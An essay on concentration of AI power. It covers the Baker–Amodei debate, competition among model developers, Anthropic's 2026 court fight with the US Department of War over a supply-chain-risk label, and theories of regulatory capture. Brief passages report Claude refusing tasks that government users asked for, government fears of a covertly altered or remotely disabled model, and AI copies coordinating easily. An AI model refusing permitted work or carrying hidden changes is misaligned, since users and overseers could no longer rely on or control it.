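In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Baker's broader argument, which doesn't depend on the rumour, is that concentrating powerful AI among a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely, Webull reported. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who co-hosts the podcast, added that a regulator would create a queue of models awaiting approval.

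Baker treats companies and the government that works with them as a single danger, which is an advantage over arguments that address only one of them.

In a post replying to Baker, Amodei argued that society doesn't have to choose between regulating AI and distributing it widely, because fair institutions can themselves spread power. He drew an analogy to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also thinks AI tends to concentrate power whether or not anyone regulates it, because better models come from more computing power. Open weights help somewhat, in his view, but mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips.

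The court analogy is a short version of Pettit's argument, and it is right about what good institutions can do. But Baker's alternative is competition, which is much better than a mob. Also, unlike most regulators, courts act only when someone brings a case, hear both sides, and give reasons in public. So the analogy better supports a tribunal for customers whom a company has cut off than an agency that approves models.

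Kahn answers Sacks with a different comparison, to San Francisco's restaurants, which have to follow a great many rules and still number more than three thousand. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulation always destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about AI. A restaurant costs little to open, and a rule that closed one in twenty would leave diners plenty of choice, whereas customers would notice if a rule closed one frontier AI company.

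Both sides have money at stake. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic releases no open weights and didn't sign a letter against restricting them, which the chipmaker Nvidia organised. Free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones, which Kahn reports were earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year as the company prepared to go public. Amodei still opposes a ban. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he accepts that open models can widen access and give customers more control, and asks for narrower measures, such as tighter limits on chip exports to authoritarian governments.

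Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whom Baker cited, said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. But Meta plans to auction computing power to paying users of its AI tools, and Reece (2026) pointed out that Meta has itself concentrated a great deal of power over the web. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the safety warnings, at least, are sincere, because many company leaders gave them before they had companies. He is probably right, but those leaders can be sincere and still favour rules that suit them.

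A middle position is that decentralisation works only within a framework of institutions. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* presents an argument of this kind. Most questions about AI arise when somebody uses a model in a particular field, and institutions with expertise in that field are best placed to answer them. An AI company would then have to satisfy many institutions, which is harder than capturing one regulator. But however many of these institutions there are, a handful of companies would still make the best models, and some problems, such as keeping a model's weights secure, need governments to coordinate.

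This seems more realistic than relying on markets alone. Even Taylor's markets need courts to enforce contracts and a state that pays for people to leave. So people who want to disperse AI need public power too, and their real disagreement with Amodei is about whether it should include power over the developers.

### Whether customers and rivals can leave

Galbraith had given up on competition in industries with a few giant firms, so it matters whether AI is becoming such an industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024) found fierce competition. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but a year later fourteen companies had surpassed the original GPT-4. Based on people's comparisons of answers from pairs of models, OpenAI's newest model would be expected to beat Google's only about 52 percent of the time and fifth-placed Meta's about 57 percent. OpenAI had also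 cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent in less than eighteen months.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless thought the market might tip towards monopoly. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers, though the market was growing too. Users tend to stay with products they know. The company with the best model can also use it to build the next one faster, which could widen its lead. Nearly all the developers also buy chips from Nvidia, which by one estimate had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

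Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two. AI's costs resemble a railway's, in that training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, but Goldstein and Salib say the training cost is small compared with the market. They put it at perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, against roughly $5 billion to answer users' questions and more than $10 billion in revenue.

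Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that followers can catch up cheaply. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and it far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. They also doubt that a company with more users will pull ahead by collecting more data from them. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good engineers than on having many users.

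One of Goldstein and Salib's reasons for expecting cheap followers is weaker than it looks. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model six months later would still cost 2^(−6/8) × $1 billion, or about $600 million. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their other reason, which is that performance improves slowly as computing power increases, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model can save most of the cost. They also deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, although ten competing models might all run on one supplier's chips.

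According to Goldstein and Salib, developers such as Meta and DeepSeek consistently offer open models that would have been among the best in the world six months earlier. A model six months behind may be nearly as good as the newest for a newspaper searching its archives, but the delay could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers use the newest models.

The six-month figure doesn't measure the cost of switching, which was most of the hospital's problem. The gap could also widen if developers stopped publishing open models. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) is pessimistic about decentralisation because AI systems keep getting bigger and need ever larger data centres.

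Events in June 2026 tested how easily customers can leave. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic had unsettled developers with sudden rule changes, including a requirement that it keep data from use of its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days. The US Commerce Department then required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost.

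Fable 5's users could turn to other companies. If the order had covered every American developer, a British hospital would have had far fewer alternatives, and a right of appeal against Anthropic would not have helped it. A hospital running an open model on its own computers could have kept using it. The best argument for open weights is that they protect people from governments as well as companies, because nobody can easily take back a downloaded copy.

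Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, would make this protection compulsory by requiring any company that offers a model to the public to publish the weights the same day. Customers could then always keep the model they had built on, provided they could find the computers to run it. But this requirement would itself be a stringent regulation, and because it exempts internal models, a company could respond by keeping its best model to itself. That would widen the gap Howard warned about between people with full access and everyone else.

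Competition might also work well now and fail later. A forum post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, argues that rivals can restrain a leader only if they notice the threat and join forces before the leader outgrows them all. Napoleon's conquests slowed enough for a coalition to form against him, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. Revenue is a crude measure of power, and the post accepts that Anthropic's rivals are still stronger together. But a commenter gave another good reason for concern, which is that copies of a single AI may have much less trouble coordinating than the staff of large organisations have always had.

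### People who are not customers

Being able to leave a provider gives customers some protection against high prices, bad terms and threats to withdraw a model, but it does much less for people who never chose the model. Someone whose bank rejects her loan application can try another bank, but if most banks score applicants with the same model, she will probably get the same answer. And if a criminal uses AI to break into a clinic's records, the patients can't leave the developer, because they were never its customers.

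Markets always have this problem to some degree. A review of Eric MacGilvray's *Liberal Freedom* (2022) raises the question of why societies permit trade when they know it will inevitably harm some people, often unintentionally. Societies usually permit it and add rules about the harm. Howard favoured one such rule, liability, but it works only if the victims can find the person responsible and that person can pay.

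Competition can even make matters worse for outsiders. In Taylor's version of the drinks cupboard, Andrea could dismiss her strict keeper on a bad evening and hire one who hands over the key at once, so the arrangement protects her only if she can't switch keepers quickly. Similarly, a customer who wants help with a cyberattack can leave a careful AI company for a careless one, or retrain an open model to stop refusing.

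Defenders of open models reply that most people are not criminals and that the rest of society can use the same models to protect itself. Howard argued this in 2023, and the technologist Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that wide access is safer than a few tightly controlled models. Amodei denies that open weights necessarily favour defenders. Whether they do probably depends on the danger. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's owners can use the same model to find and fix it. Hospitals can't fix their patients' immune systems this way, so a model that helps someone make a pathogen is much more worrying.

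On Pettit's view, a criminal who can attack people with impunity dominates them, even though he is far weaker than any AI company. Dispersing AI could therefore free customers from domination by one powerful company but expose everybody to domination by many weaker actors. Publishing dangerous weights is also a harder mistake to correct than wrongly holding back a model, because a regulator can allow a release a month later but a developer can't recall published weights.

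## Whether courts can keep government power over AI firms in check

A minister can do little to a newspaper that runs an open model on its own computers, but most people depend on a few AI companies that a government can threaten. Their protection from public domination therefore depends partly on whether those companies can win against the government in court. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, tested this. Two federal courts reviewed closely related decisions by the same official and reached opposite results within a month.

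### How the dispute began

Neither side contests most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change the model or switch it off once the Department had installed it.

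In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to attack people on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the remaining restrictions.

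Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the Department had many other suppliers, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

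Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to defence, and that his decision was final. The formal paperwork followed on March 3. Hegseth relied on two laws, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

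### Two laws and two courts

Both laws let the Department exclude a risky supplier of information technology and require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but their differences turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 (first enacted in 2011) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
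| Notice to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond come first, except in urgent cases |
| Court | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost 2–1 on September 25 |

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. According to Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'* (2026), she wrote that if the Department was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude.

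The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The ruling left Anthropic protected from only one of the two designations.

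### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin's final ruling on August 27 held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused Section 3252.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The memo was dated March 2, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, and the government stopped relying on this claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. But the Department tests each new version and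 decides whether to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Officials also had not acted as if they feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later that spring, the government discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

Lin found that the Department had skipped safeguards too. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official handling the negotiations. The law required it to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees discussed none. His ban on doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis, as the government's lawyers admitted. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded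 his constitutional powers, and she left the Department free to buy AI from other companies.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which held that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

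Anthropic argued that Section 4713 covers only people with bad intentions. The majority disagreed, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. The judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word implies a bad motive, so the majority considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its reasons.

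The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it favoured regulating AI. The majority also considered the process fair, because the Department promptly told the company about the decision and then let it respond.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product that the Department considers unreasonable.

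The majority has a point about engineering, because an officer whose software won't carry out an order during a battle doesn't care much whether the supplier meant well. But Henderson seems right about the law. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and a supplier that openly negotiates its terms is doing something quite different. The majority's reading also lets the Secretary decide which restrictions are unreasonable, which gives him wide discretion over every supplier.

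### Why the courts could differ

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. A company that openly limits its product may "manipulate" it without being "an adversary". The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin considered the president's order, the ban on doing business with Anthropic and the Section 3252 designation together. The hostile language of the first two made the motive for the third easier to see. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain.

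This doesn't explain why they disagreed about free speech and fair process, where they were judging largely the same events. CCIA points out that the majority called for "more deference" to the Department on national security. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but checked its account against the evidence. She described two incidents, probably the same ones, very differently. In one, by her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

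Part of the majority's explanation, that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, is hard to reconcile with the California record. If that were the reason, accepting the term should have solved the problem. But government lawyers told Lin that the Department feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that agreeing to Hegseth's demand would not have spared the company.

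On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and according to the Clearinghouse it was still open in mid-November.

### Two readings of the dispute

On one reading, the state punished a critic and so gained power over people who work in AI and might otherwise criticise the government. Pettit would not say that it dominated Anthropic itself, since a corporation can't be dominated. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions threatened to chill debate among those best placed to understand the technology. The episode also fails Pettit's tough-luck test, because a company's staff can hardly attribute a decision to bad luck under impartial rules when the official who made it accuses the company of arrogance and betrayal.

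On the other reading, a private supplier tried to limit what an elected government may lawfully do. Americans elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws on surveillance and war, but they have no vote at Anthropic. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, takes a similar position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

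The best evidence for this second reading is Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions by telephone. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Under a fixed contract term, officers know in advance what they can use the model for. Exceptions granted by telephone are worse than a flat prohibition by Pettit's standard, because they depend on executives' judgement that day, and a commander who might need one would have reason to stay on good terms with them.

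Still, the company's power over the Department was modest. The Department could refuse to sign, and by Hegseth's account it had plenty of other suppliers. If only one company could provide a good enough model, its terms would determine what the military could do, and the second reading would be much stronger.

The word "lawful" also protects Americans less than it seems to. If AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible before Congress has considered them, they may be lawful only because no law yet forbids them. Pettit would want Congress to decide. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute, because it lasts only as long as the company's resolve and works only if other suppliers refuse too. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department, with safeguards that Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

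The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The principle that private suppliers should not decide how the military operates gives the Department good reason to end a contract and buy elsewhere, but no reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin made a similar distinction between the government's power as a party to contracts and its power as a sovereign. In Galbraith's terms, a strong buyer was bargaining with a strong supplier until the buyer began to use powers that no private customer has.

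The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, which also covers contractors, is the harder case. Even if the Department stopped buying Claude, it could still receive Claude inside other companies' products, so it has some reason to go further than an ordinary customer. Lin replied that normal contracting rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had never mentioned this problem. Government lawyers also described the Section 3252 designation as much narrower than Hegseth had announced. They said military contractors could still use Claude for their other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary.

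### Whether Anthropic could contest the decision

Pettit thinks people control the state partly by being able to challenge what it does. That requires notice of the decision, reasons for it, a body that can overturn it, and some effect when the challenge succeeds.

Anthropic knew that Hegseth might designate it, but it had no chance to answer the case against it first. It received a letter on March 4, the day after the designation, and Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in a brief that it did not receive the written determination under Section 4713 until March 19. The delay mattered because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude works, which Anthropic could have quickly corrected. Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had held in another case that the government should normally hear from a company before labelling it a Chinese military company.

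The Department gave reasons, but they changed once Anthropic could reply to them. The law worked fairly well here because Section 3252 made officials write down their findings, so Lin could compare what they wrote in March with what their lawyers argued in July and see which required steps they had left out.

Anthropic could also contest the decision quickly, at least in California, where it won a temporary order 17 days after suing. Civil liberties groups, former judges, retired officers and employees of rival companies filed briefs supporting it. The Department's own review was less useful. Anthropic asked the Department to reconsider, did not get an answer until around the start of June, and had to file a second petition in the D.C. Circuit.

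Courts can review this kind of government pressure only if a company is willing to challenge it. The "all lawful uses" clause came before the courts because Anthropic refused it. If another supplier disliked the clause but signed it to avoid the treatment Anthropic received, no judge would review the pressure on that supplier.

Winning in court gave Anthropic substantial but incomplete relief. After the March order, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports that the administration was complying and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The August ruling went against both the government-wide ban and the ban on doing business with Anthropic. But it did not affect the Section 4713 designation, which had remained in force throughout. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic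 a supply chain risk* that the September decision lets the Department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

The courts stopped the government from cutting Anthropic off from much of its market, but not from excluding it from the government's own purchases. This is a real protection against public domination, though it is weakest on national security, where officials have the most dangerous powers and judges are most inclined to trust them.

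### What months of uncertainty cost

A company can lose customers while it waits for a court to rule, even if it wins. Before the March order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

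These customers had reason to drop Claude even if they doubted that Hegseth's ban was legal. Suppose a contractor earns 100 a year from the military and would save 5 a year by using Claude instead of the next-best model. Dropping Claude is the better choice if the contractor thinks keeping it brings more than a 5 percent chance of losing the military work. So even a contractor that was 90 percent sure the courts would protect it would drop Claude. Lin also warned that the Department could enforce the ban quietly by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

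Conflicting rulings prolong the problem. In April, after the two courts first disagreed, WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) quoted the head of CCIA on the "substantial business uncertainty" this created. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, a step well beyond what the ruling required.

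The government replied that Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because her order had blocked most of the measures by then. The growth does show that a company as big as Anthropic can survive such a fight. A start-up with one large defence contract might have run out of money before August. Lin's ruling ordered the government to stop but did not compensate anyone for lost business. A smaller company that expected this would probably have accepted Hegseth's terms in February.

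### What follows for safety regulation

The dispute was about buying AI, and the government wanted fewer restrictions on it. No safety regulator took part. The case is therefore not evidence that rules on testing models or reporting accidents lead to political punishment.

It does support Tabarrok's broader warning that officials redirect powers to new purposes. Congress passed Section 3252 to guard against malicious code from hostile suppliers, and some fifteen years later a Secretary used it against an American company that disagreed with him over a contract. A future law that let officials block dangerous models could be misused in the same way, with worse results, because a company denied permission to release its model couldn't sell it to anyone, while a supplier excluded by the military can still sell to everyone else.

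Whether courts would catch such misuse depends partly on how much they defer to the government. They might defer less to a consumer-protection agency than to the military. But a government can describe almost any decision about frontier AI as a matter of national security, as the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 suggests.

Arguments that AI is poorly understood could make courts defer even more to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Both descriptions fit every frontier model. If courts accept unpredictability alone as a reason to act against a company, officials can use it against whichever company they dislike, and courts will have no way to tell whether the officials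 acted out of caution or revenge.

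## Whether regulators will serve the firms they oversee

The Department of War treated Anthropic as an enemy, but regulators are more often too friendly to the firms they oversee. An official who meets the same few executives every month may come to share their idea of what is reasonable, or hope to work for them one day. This can lead to capture, the use of public power to serve a private or factional interest at the public's expense.

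Regulatory capture is a problem on both theories. On Pettit's view, a captured regulator is worse than one that merely fails to control a company, because it also puts the state's power at the company's service. For example, if the regulator refuses licences to the company's rivals, a newspaper that dislikes the company's terms can no longer switch to one of them. In Galbraith's terms, the regulator adds to the company's power when it should have countered it. As in the earlier arithmetic, a tribunal protects nobody if it errs whenever the company does.

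### Telling capture from other failures

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and right blamed captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is a real danger but think people diagnose it too easily. Scholars have long cited as evidence an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while supervising the railways in name only, and to increasingly adopt the railways' point of view. But he was making a prediction, and the letter doesn't show what the commission later did.

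The claim that large AI companies support regulation to shut out rivals calls for caution. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust after paying to comply. He inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules can also survive because laws are hard to change or because the public likes them. Showing that a company had captured an AI regulator would require evidence that the company's influence changed a decision in a way that harmed the public.

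AI companies and their backers have the money to seek influence. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, an opposing group that wants lighter regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill.

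None of this proves capture. The division within the industry also offers some protection, since a regulator is easier to capture when the companies all want the same thing. But both sides depend heavily on money from AI. People whose loan applications are scored by a model have no comparable fund, and neither side has much reason to campaign for them.

### Why withdrawing the state does not solve the problem

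George Stigler, who criticised Galbraith's theory, also helped found the modern theory of regulatory capture. Some who share his view think the only cure is to stop regulating. Bagg (2021), in *Fighting Power with Power*, argues that deregulation would also help dominant groups. A state that stops regulating an industry still enforces contracts and property rights, and small differences in those rules can greatly affect who gains. An AI company with no regulator would still rely on the courts to uphold the terms that let it cut off a customer.

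Private power also grows if nobody restrains it. Bagg thinks constitutions and elections can resist capture only up to a point, and that some company or coalition will eventually become strong enough to overcome them. So the state has to keep private power from becoming too concentrated, as well as limit what its own officials can do.

Bagg's main example is health care. The United States relies on private insurers under heavy regulation, while many European governments provide care more directly. The American state's smaller role does not seem to have protected the system from capture. Bagg notes that doctors' representatives shaped it to suit doctors, and that Congress wrote the system's largest recent reform in close consultation with insurers. People notice when a public service that nearly everyone uses gets worse, and they know whom to blame, but they find it much harder to trace a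 bad result to a licensing rule.

Bagg distinguishes four ways for the state to be involved in an industry. It can provide a service itself, compete with private providers, regulate those providers, or only enforce general laws. He doesn't rank them, because the safest choice depends on the industry. The health care example might favour a public AI model for schools and clinics, where users would notice poor service. It would be a much weaker argument for making the state the only provider of AI, since people also use AI models to learn about their government.

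### Why Bagg distrusts collective control

Some socialists would go further and bring powerful companies under public ownership, so that the people could control them together. Bagg thinks real publics can't exercise this kind of control, because most people know little about politics and even the well-informed tend to reason in ways that flatter their own group.

Even perfectly informed voters would face a problem. Suppose three voters must choose whether to license a leading AI company, break it up or leave it alone.

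| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | License | Break up | Leave alone |
| B | Break up | Leave alone | License |
| C | Leave alone | License | Break up |

Two of the three prefer licensing to breaking up, two prefer breaking up to leaving alone, and two prefer leaving alone to licensing. The option introduced last will therefore win, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Bagg says that in practice, people with concentrated private power do much to shape the agenda.

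He values elections for a different reason. When no faction has a secure hold on office, each has reason not to abuse powers that its opponents may soon inherit. This justifies giving the state a monopoly on force under elected leaders, but not giving it the factories and the media as well, because opponents would then have few resources to resist it. A government that owned every frontier AI company would create the same danger.

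This challenges Pettit's hopes for popular control. He could answer that the courts, media and protests he relies on don't require the public to have a single will. That is a fair answer, and it brings him close to Bagg in practice. But Bagg promises less than Pettit, because people can keep any faction from having a secure hold on the state without being able to direct what the state does.

### Bagg's rules of thumb

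Bagg wants policies that give officials little discretion, give companies few opportunities to influence a decision, and keep companies from growing strong enough to capture their regulators. He draws on the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, who contrasts managerial and structural regulation. A managerial regulator tries to fine-tune an industry, so it needs detailed information that often only the companies have, and its staff may adopt the companies' outlook while gathering it. A structural regulator sets a few clear limits, such as a cap on the size of banks, and requires companies to show that a risky new product is worth having.

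A fixed notice period before an AI company withdraws a model from a hospital would be a good structural rule, because a judge could apply it without understanding how the model works. Deciding whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen is harder. Even if the company has to prove the model is safe, somebody must judge its evidence, most of which comes from the company's own tests. Bagg's advice therefore works better for protecting customers than for preventing catastrophes.

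On procedure, Bagg recommends giving someone the job of opposing the agency. The agency could employ official contrarians, or outsiders could challenge its decisions and recover their costs when they win. He would also have randomly chosen citizens sit on oversight juries, as in criminal trials. A jury would hear the agency defend a particular decision, such as approving a merger or a defence contract worth over a billion dollars, and hear opponents attack it. The jury would then approve the decision, reject it or send it for further review. Companies couldn't cultivate the jurors years in advance, and few jurors would have a career in the industry to protect.

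Juries would still depend on organised groups to bring challenges and hire experts. Bagg also expects powerful companies to learn to manipulate any new procedure over time, so he wants ordinary people to have points in the process where organising gives them leverage.

### The game between a firm and its regulator

Bagg wants regulators to keep their distance from companies. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, show that distance has a drawback. They begin with a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a polluting firm can serve the purpose of the rules or evade it. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or be strict and insist on every rule. The results for one year are as follows.

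| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons of pollution removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they meet only once, they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although cooperation would have removed more pollution for less money.

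The firm and the agency can do better if they keep dealing with each other. Suppose the agency is flexible until the firm cheats, then strict until the firm stops, a strategy known as tit for tat. A firm that starts cheating and never stops saves $1 million in the first year and pays an extra $1 million in every later year. Let δ be the weight the firm gives to money one year ahead, which also reflects the chance that it will still be dealing with the agency by then. The later losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), in millions of dollars. They exceed the first year's saving if δ is greater than one half.

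*Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, gives the general conditions for cooperation to last: δ must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). T is a player's payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner, R from mutual cooperation, P when neither cooperates, and S from being exploited. In Scholz's example, both fractions equal one half for each player.

Cooperation between regulators and firms requires the same people to expect to deal with one another for a long time, which also makes corruption easier. An official who visits a firm every year can collect a bribe each time, and each side has time to find out whether it can trust the other. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that police corruption is more common in squads that deal with gambling and prostitution, where officers keep meeting the same lawbreakers, than in squads that investigate murders.

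An earlier study by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky covered 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. The results could mean that these agencies had learned to cooperate with the companies or that the companies had captured them. A frontier AI regulator would oversee few companies and would probably recruit from the same small group of experts as they do, so conditions would be unusually favorable to both cooperation and capture.

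Agencies traditionally guard against corruption by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion. But rotation gives inspectors little reason to build trust with a company, and inspectors who must enforce every rule cannot reward a company for behaving well.

### When some capture is desirable

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a matter of degree. In their model, an agency gives weight α to the firm's interests and 1 − α to everyone else's, so a completely captured agency has an α of 1. An agency with an α of 0 ignores the firm's costs, even though the firm's owners and staff are also members of the public.

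They distinguish three kinds of capture by the change each one brings about. In inefficient capture, the firm and agency had been cooperating, but the firm starts evading the rules and the agency lets it. In zero-sum capture, the two had been fighting and the agency gives in, so the firm gains and others lose. Efficient capture turns a fight into cooperation that leaves both sides better off, because the agency now cares enough about the firm not to punish it when it behaves well.

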